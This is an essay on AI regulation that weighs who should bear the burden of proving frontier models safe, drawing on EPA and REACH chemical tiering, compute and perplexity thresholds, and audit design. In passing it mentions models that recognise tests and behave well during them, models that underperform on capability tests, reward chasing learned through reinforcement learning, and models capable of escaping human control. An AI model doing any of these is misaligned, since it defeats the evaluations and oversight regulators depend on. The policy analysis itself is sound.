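*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models. Its main example is a failed California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It did so partly by using more computing power for each answer, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

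A law could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Some risks also lie outside any single model. A thief might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or hundreds of small models working together might do what none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, whereas a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it ships because its maker grows careless.

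One suggested trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This threshold is easy to check and exempts start-ups, but it would miss someone who spends a few million dollars retraining a model with public weights to remove its safeguards.

This argument is about what a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, including whether they should have to prove safety. A law aimed at companies can still require proof in advance, just as banks need official permission to open. A regulator could require a developer to show that its security and testing are sound, then let it release ordinary updates without seeking approval each time.

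### Which burden does each argument support?

| Argument | On producing evidence | On bearing doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows most and tests cheaply | Strong reason for the developer to do it | None |
| The developer profits | The developer should pay | Weak |
| Others bear the harm | Weak | Doubt should count against release |
| Some harm is irreversible | Evidence should come before release | Doubt should count against release |
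| Safety can't be proved | No objection to reporting tests | Strong objection if the standard is high |
| Delay costs lives | Objection only to slow tests | Strong objection |
| Large companies gain | Tests are a fixed cost | An uncertain wait hurts small companies more |
| Regulators may be captured | Developers may slant their evidence | A veto gives officials more to trade |
| Work moves abroad | Small effect if tests are cheap | Larger effect |
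| Models are the wrong target | Evidence should cover the company too | None |

The objections to making developers produce evidence of safety are mostly about cost, which a legislature can reduce by choosing the tests well. It is harder to answer the objections to ruling against developers when the evidence is inconclusive, because any answer has to give some people's losses less weight than others'.

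### Let the developer test and the government persuade

One compromise that follows from the table is to make the developer run specified tests and hand over the results, but make the government show that the danger justifies stopping the release. Good evidence often settles the matter regardless of who has the burden of persuasion. In the example with the $100 billion misuse, more testing might narrow the range from 0.1–10% to 2–10%, in which case the government would win, or to 0.1–0.5%, in which case nobody would have grounds to object to the release.

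Developers should have to submit safety results before releasing a model, because they may not finish research they promise to do afterward. Carpenter cites a study of the follow-up research that companies had promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments, even though they would need the FDA's approval again for their next products. The law should also say what happens if a developer never submits the results. The simplest rule is to keep the product off the market until the filing is complete, so a developer can't gain by leaving out the most awkward test.

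The compromise fails when no available test can narrow the range. This is roughly the case for loss of human control, where the potential harm is greatest. The government would then lose, as the EPA often did, because it lacked evidence that nobody could have supplied.

### Make the developer pay for harm afterwards

The other compromise requires no proof before release. Anyone the model harms can sue, and the fear of paying damages makes the developer careful. Sachs accepts that this works reasonably well for surgery and chainsaws, where the victim knows what happened and who did it. Donald Elliott and Ortwin Renn go further and argue that lawsuits in the United States are at least as important in regulating chemicals as the EPA's work under the 1976 Act.

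Sachs disagrees, because a cancer may appear decades after the exposure and the patient may never learn which chemical caused it. Lawsuits can also discourage research, since a company's own worrying study becomes evidence against it. Some AI harms would be easier to trace. If a coding agent deletes a customer's records, the logs will usually show what it did and when. But if someone uses a model with public weights to plan an attack, investigators may never find out which model it was.

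Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the danger, even though the safeguard would save everyone else an expected $980 million a year.

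Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the damage would want evidence of safety before the model was released. The developer would then have to persuade the insurer instead of an official. Insurers can price the risk of car crashes well because crashes happen often. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they would probably cap coverage or refuse it, and legislators would have to decide whether an uninsured developer may release its model.

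## How should the burden change with the level of risk?

A law can vary the burden of proof with an AI model's risk, requiring very little evidence of safety for one that drafts office emails and a great deal for one that could help someone design a pathogen. Legislators need a reason to treat the two differently and a way to tell them apart. A simple decision rule gives the reason. Chemical regulators have decades of experience sorting products by risk, some of it discouraging.

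### When is it better to withhold a model?

Let *p* be the chance that a model is unsafe, *H* the harm it does if it is unsafe and the developer releases it, and *D* the loss from withholding a model that is in fact safe. Releasing the model does an average harm of *pH*. Withholding it costs (1 − *p*)*D* on average, because the loss occurs only if the model was safe. Without further evidence, withholding is better when

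*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

Rearranging this gives *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*). The right-hand side is the lowest chance of danger that justifies withholding the model, so it acts as a standard of proof that depends on the stakes. The table shows this threshold for three models, using invented numbers.

| Model | *p* | *H* | *D* | Average harm if released | Average loss if withheld | Withhold if *p* exceeds |
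|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 2% | $20 million | $40 million | $0.4 million | $39 million | 67% |
| Coding agent with access to customers' servers | 5% | $2 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $190 million | 9% |
| Frontier model with strong skills in biology | 2% | $500 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $4.9 billion | 1% |

The regulator should allow the release of the first two models and block the frontier model, even though the coding agent is more likely than the frontier model to be unsafe. If the government had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, all three would go on sale.

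### What is a test worth?

Suppose a test flags 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 coding agents like the one in the table, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe. The test flags 45 of the unsafe agents and 95 of the safe ones. A flagged agent therefore has a 32% chance of being unsafe, which is above the 9% threshold, so the regulator should withhold it. An agent that passes has a 0.6% chance, so the regulator should release it.

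Five unsafe agents still reach customers and do $10 billion of harm, and withholding the 95 safe ones costs $19 billion. Together these losses average $29 million per agent, compared with $100 million if the regulator releases every agent untested. The test is therefore worth ordering if it costs less than $71 million per agent, including the cost of delay.

For the frontier model, the same test changes the decision in the other direction. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 2% to 0.2%, so the regulator can release a model it would otherwise withhold. Testing reduces the average loss from $4.9 billion to about $1.5 billion. For the office assistant, the test is a waste of money, because the regulator should release the assistant even if the test flags it, since a flagged assistant has only a 16% chance of being unsafe.

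Test accuracy matters most for the frontier model. If the test catches only half of unsafe models, a frontier model that passes still has a 1.1% chance of being unsafe, just above its threshold, so the regulator should withhold the model whatever the result. That test would still be worth up to $31 million for the coding agent. Unfortunately, the most capable models are also the most likely to recognize a test and behave well during it, which can make the test less accurate.

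### What the rule leaves out

The rule has no separate term for irreversible harm, although *H* can include part of it. If the developer hosts the coding agent and can shut it down after a tenth of the damage, *H* falls to $200 million and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. If the developer publishes the weights, *H* stays at $2 billion. A law should therefore consider how a developer releases a model as well as what the model can do. The rule also leaves out what officials might learn by waiting.

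The rule also gives no answer when nobody knows whether *p* is above or below the threshold, so the outcome in those cases has to depend on who bears the burden of persuasion. And the rule fails if *H* has no finite value, as some people would say of human extinction, because any chance of danger above zero would then justify withholding the model.

The rule also applies to each release separately. If each of 20 frontier models has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, each is below the 1% threshold, but there is about a 10% chance that at least one is unsafe. A country might accept each of these risks but not the combined risk.

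Finally, the rule treats *p* as fixed, but the law can change it, because a developer that expects a strict review has a reason to build a safer model.

### Small volumes and large molecules

The EPA has sorted new chemicals into tiers for decades. A company can avoid a full premanufacture notice if it satisfies the agency that its chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. GAO reported that by June 2005 the EPA had handled 7,888 low-volume exemptions and 2,530 polymer exemptions, besides the 32,000 chemicals companies had submitted for full review.

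The low-volume exemption has a limit of 10,000 kilograms a year and requires only a shorter notice. The company bears the burden of persuasion even though this tier is meant for lower risks, but the review takes only 30 days, and a company that fails can still submit a full notice.

The rule also makes missing information count against the company. eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions*, the federal text of the rule, lets a company leave the worker exposure section blank if it doesn't know how much of the chemical will reach workers. The EPA then generally assumes more exposure than even the most exposed person would have. It also assumes that the company will make the full 10,000 kilograms unless it binds itself to a lower amount. The EPA must refuse the exemption if the chemical "may cause" cancer, other serious illness or significant environmental damage, however little the company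 plans to make.

Weight is a poor guide to the danger of chemicals that last for decades. CDX Regulatory News' *TSCA* (2025) notes that the exempted chemicals historically included some PFAS. The EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2024) excluded all PFAS from the exemption, along with certain other toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things. It also reversed the default, so a company now has to wait for the EPA's approval even after the 30 days have passed.

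For polymers, the EPA asks for much less. It concluded that exposure to large polymers that don't dissolve in water, as a class, had an "exceedingly low probability" of causing unreasonable risk. Since 1995, companies have been able to make qualifying polymers without telling the EPA beforehand. *A Practical Understanding of the Polymer Exemption* explains that the company certifies in its own files that the polymer qualifies, keeps records, and tells the EPA by the end of the following January how many exempt polymers it has started making.

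EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* says the 1995 change moved the burden of ensuring eligibility from the agency to the manufacturer. About 34% of earlier notices would have qualified, so the change freed EPA scientists to spend more time on riskier chemicals. The exemption works because a chemist can measure a molecule's size and an inspector can repeat the measurement. It excludes polymers that break down, some that absorb water and some that contain fluorinated chains, even if they meet the size requirement.

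### More tonnes, more tests

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, applies tiers to old chemicals as well as new ones. Before REACH, the EU listed about 100,000 existing chemicals. GAO found that between 1993 and October 2003, European authorities had selected only 140 of them for risk assessment.

REACH makes companies produce the evidence, and requires more of it as the tonnage rises. Registration begins at one tonne a year, where the basic tests include skin irritation, mutations in bacteria and harm to water fleas, although some low-priority existing chemicals needed less. At ten tonnes, the company normally adds a 28-day study of repeated doses. At 100 tonnes, it adds a 90-day study and a study of harm to fetuses, and at 1,000 tonnes, further studies of reproduction. Companies that make the same chemical share the data and the cost.

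Companies had to register existing chemicals in three stages. The deadline was December 2010 for chemicals made in the largest quantities, and for smaller quantities of known carcinogens and some other dangerous substances. It was 2013 for other chemicals above 100 tonnes and 2018 for the rest. A company that missed its deadline could not legally keep selling the chemical.

The deadlines worked well in one respect, the number of substances covered. After the last deadline, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the system, counted more than 21,000 registered substances. In the United States, test rules and formal agreements had covered fewer than 250 existing chemicals in about 25 years.

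The quality of the dossiers was much worse. When a company registers a chemical, ECHA checks that the dossier is complete, but not whether the studies are adequate. If ECHA raises no objection within three weeks, the company can start making a new chemical. In 2018, ECHA examined 286 dossiers more closely and found important safety information missing from about three-quarters. That share overstates the problem, because ECHA had looked for dossiers that were likely to have gaps. But German government scientists examined dossiers for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes more broadly and found that roughly a third did not comply. Many companies had relied on data from similar chemicals without adequately justifying the comparison.

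The companies could generally keep selling while ECHA asked for the missing studies, which might take years. The law originally required ECHA to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, but the European Commission later raised this to 20%.

REACH therefore moved the burden of production to companies but did little at first to enforce it. For most chemicals, the burden of persuasion stayed with the authorities, who still had to justify a restriction. The exception is a list of especially dangerous chemicals that need authorization. To keep using one, a company has to show that it controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

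An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. If developers can release a model as soon as they file a document with all the required headings, officials will receive many documents but may learn little from them.

### Ways to sort AI models

Laws on frontier AI mostly use training compute to decide which models need more scrutiny, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it the common first measure for this purpose. Compute is easy to count, but as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less of it. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

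Measured capability is closer to what legislators care about, but tests become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, was once a standard measure. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. A score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A law that put every model scoring over 90% in the top tier would soon have included many ordinary models.

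A capable model is also not necessarily dangerous. The *Intolerable Risk* report calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but direct estimates of the risk of a rare catastrophe may span too wide a range to give a clear threshold. The report recommends a margin of safety. If experts think the danger starts at a score of 60 and the test may be wrong by ten points, the stricter duties should start at 50 or lower.

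Basing the burden on intended use works well for a product with one purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. The low-volume exemption also considers intended use, and generally limits a company to the uses and the factory it described. A developer can enforce similar limits to some extent on a general-purpose model it hosts, but not on one whose weights are public.

A developer's size is easy to check from its accounts, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a particular model. A huge company may release a harmless translation tool.

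The pace of progress can show when the thresholds need revision, though it can't sort individual models into tiers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that one measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text, on which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the next tier began 0.05 below today's best model, officials would have less than four months to prepare at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

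Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other signs to watch: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A regulator could require a review of the tiers whenever any of the three changes sharply.

### A limit based on perplexity

Perplexity, the measure that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham studied, is central to a recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

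Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and lower is better. The model reads text it has never seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gave the token that came next a probability of *q*, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. The pretraining loss is the average over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were tossing a coin each time.

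OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next important range to be between 0.68 and 0.7.

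On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

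In this tier system, the developer must produce the evidence, any remaining doubt counts against the developer, and the default is to stop. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The burden of persuasion has no force unless someone is responsible for deciding whether the developer has met it.

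Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write software and solve scientific problems.

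Kaplan's figures for three older OpenAI models show that loss can be a poor guide to capability. On Anthropic's index of overall capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, although both have a loss of about 0.90. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

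Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because it can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's post also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because each tests its models on its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the way a model divides text into tokens also affects its score. A third party could partly fix this by testing every company's models on the same hidden text, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

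Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might have to search the training data and methods to find a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit with a reasonable outside judge, because it would slow development and people could improve it later.

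On this evidence, perplexity is useful as one of several triggers but a poor one by itself. A law could put a model in a higher tier if it crosses a threshold for any one of compute, perplexity or measured capability. A developer would then have to manipulate all three to stay in the lower tier. However, a larger number of harmless models would also end up in the higher tier.

### Who should prove which tier a model belongs to?

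The manufacturer of a new polymer decides whether it qualifies for an exemption, and the EPA may check later. For chemicals made in low volumes, the EPA decides before production starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold belongs in the upper tier, but lets the developer argue otherwise.

The EU's approach suits AI best if both the developer and the regulator can challenge a model's presumed tier. A developer whose model crosses any trigger should have to show that it belongs in a lower tier, because the developer has the model and the test results. If a model crosses none, the regulator should have to give a reason for moving it up. That reason shouldn't have to be strong, since a model in the upper tier only gets a closer look. If it did, the regulator would need evidence of danger before it could ask for any, as the EPA did under the old section 4.

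A developer will complain if its model is put in too high a tier, but a model in too low a tier may go unnoticed until it does harm. The regulator therefore has to check for this second kind of mistake. The table lists ways a model could end up in too low a tier and how an auditor might find out.

| Measure | How a model could end up in too low a tier | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|---|
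| Training compute | The developer splits one training run into several, or leaves out later stages | Records of chip use and electricity that don't match the filing |
| Perplexity | The developer makes the base model worse at predicting the test text | A large improvement after a little extra training |
| Measured capability | Testers give the model few attempts or poor tools, or the model underperforms | Better scores when outsiders run the same test |
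| Intended use | Customers use the model for something else | Usage logs |
| Developer size | A large company uses a small subsidiary | Ownership and funding |

Audits should include some models that the regulator picks at random, because a company can learn what usually triggers an audit and avoid it. The fine also has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is smaller. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by putting a model in the wrong tier, and the regulator audits one filing in five and always detects the error. Only a fine above $50 million would make cheating unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that.

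Companies that make honest mistakes should be treated differently from careless or dishonest ones, as they are under the EPA's low-volume exemption. If the EPA decides after production has started that a chemical doesn't qualify, the company has 15 days to object or explain how it tried to comply. A company that was careless or dishonest must stop production within seven days of the EPA's final notice. One that acted diligently and in good faith can continue if it promptly files a full notice, unless the EPA then takes action.

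An AI regulator could apply the same rule to hosted models, except those that pose an immediate danger. It can't apply the rule once a model's weights are public, so officials should confirm the tier of open-weight models before release.

### An illustrative set of tiers

The table combines these ideas in one example of how the four parts of a burden of proof can change together.

| Tier | Who produces the evidence | Who bears the doubt | Standard of proof | Default |
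|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: crosses no trigger, like the office assistant | The developer certifies the tier and keeps records | The government | Serious harm is more likely than not | Release proceeds |
| Middle: can do costly but limited harm, like the coding agent | The developer runs tests that the regulator chooses and files the results | The government | A real possibility of serious harm | Release proceeds 30 days after a complete filing |
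| High, hosted: could contribute to a catastrophe | The developer, with evaluators whom the regulator assigns | The developer | Stated failure rates where failures can be counted; a convincing safety case for the rest | Release waits for approval |
| High, public weights | The same, including tests after outsiders retrain the model and remove its safeguards | The developer | A convincing case that the model lacks the dangerous ability | Release waits for approval |

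The standards roughly follow the invented thresholds of 67%, 9% and 1%. In the low tier, the government should need strong evidence to block a release, because withholding a useful model would usually do more harm than releasing a faulty one. In the middle tier, the developer has to pay for tests, but inconclusive results don't block the release. The 30 days begin only when the filing is complete, and someone has to check that the tests are both included and adequate, or the middle tier will have the same problem as REACH.

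In the high tier, a chance of just over 1% that a model is dangerous is enough to justify withholding it. A government could rarely prove such a small chance in court, so unresolved doubt counts against the developer. A developer that keeps control of its model can rely on safeguards as part of its safety case, but one that publishes the weights can't, so it has to show that the model is too weak to do the harm in question.

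The thresholds in the table depend on its assumptions. If withholding the frontier model would cost $50 billion instead of $5 billion, perhaps because hospitals need it during an epidemic, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. The regulator should then release the model despite the same 2% chance that it is dangerous, which weakens the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. The threshold also rises if customers would switch to a more dangerous rival, because withholding the model would then prevent less harm.

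The middle tier depends on fairly accurate tests and a regulator with enough staff to read the results within 30 days. If the regulator is short of staff, dangerous models will go on sale by default, and legislators may prefer to make developers wait. The high tier depends on developers sometimes having enough evidence to satisfy officials. For now, they wouldn't have it for a model capable enough to escape human control, so the tier would work as a ban on such models.

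The table also assumes that a hosted model's weights stay with its developer. If thieves are likely to steal the weights, the developer should have to meet the standard for public weights or first show that its security is good enough to prevent the theft.
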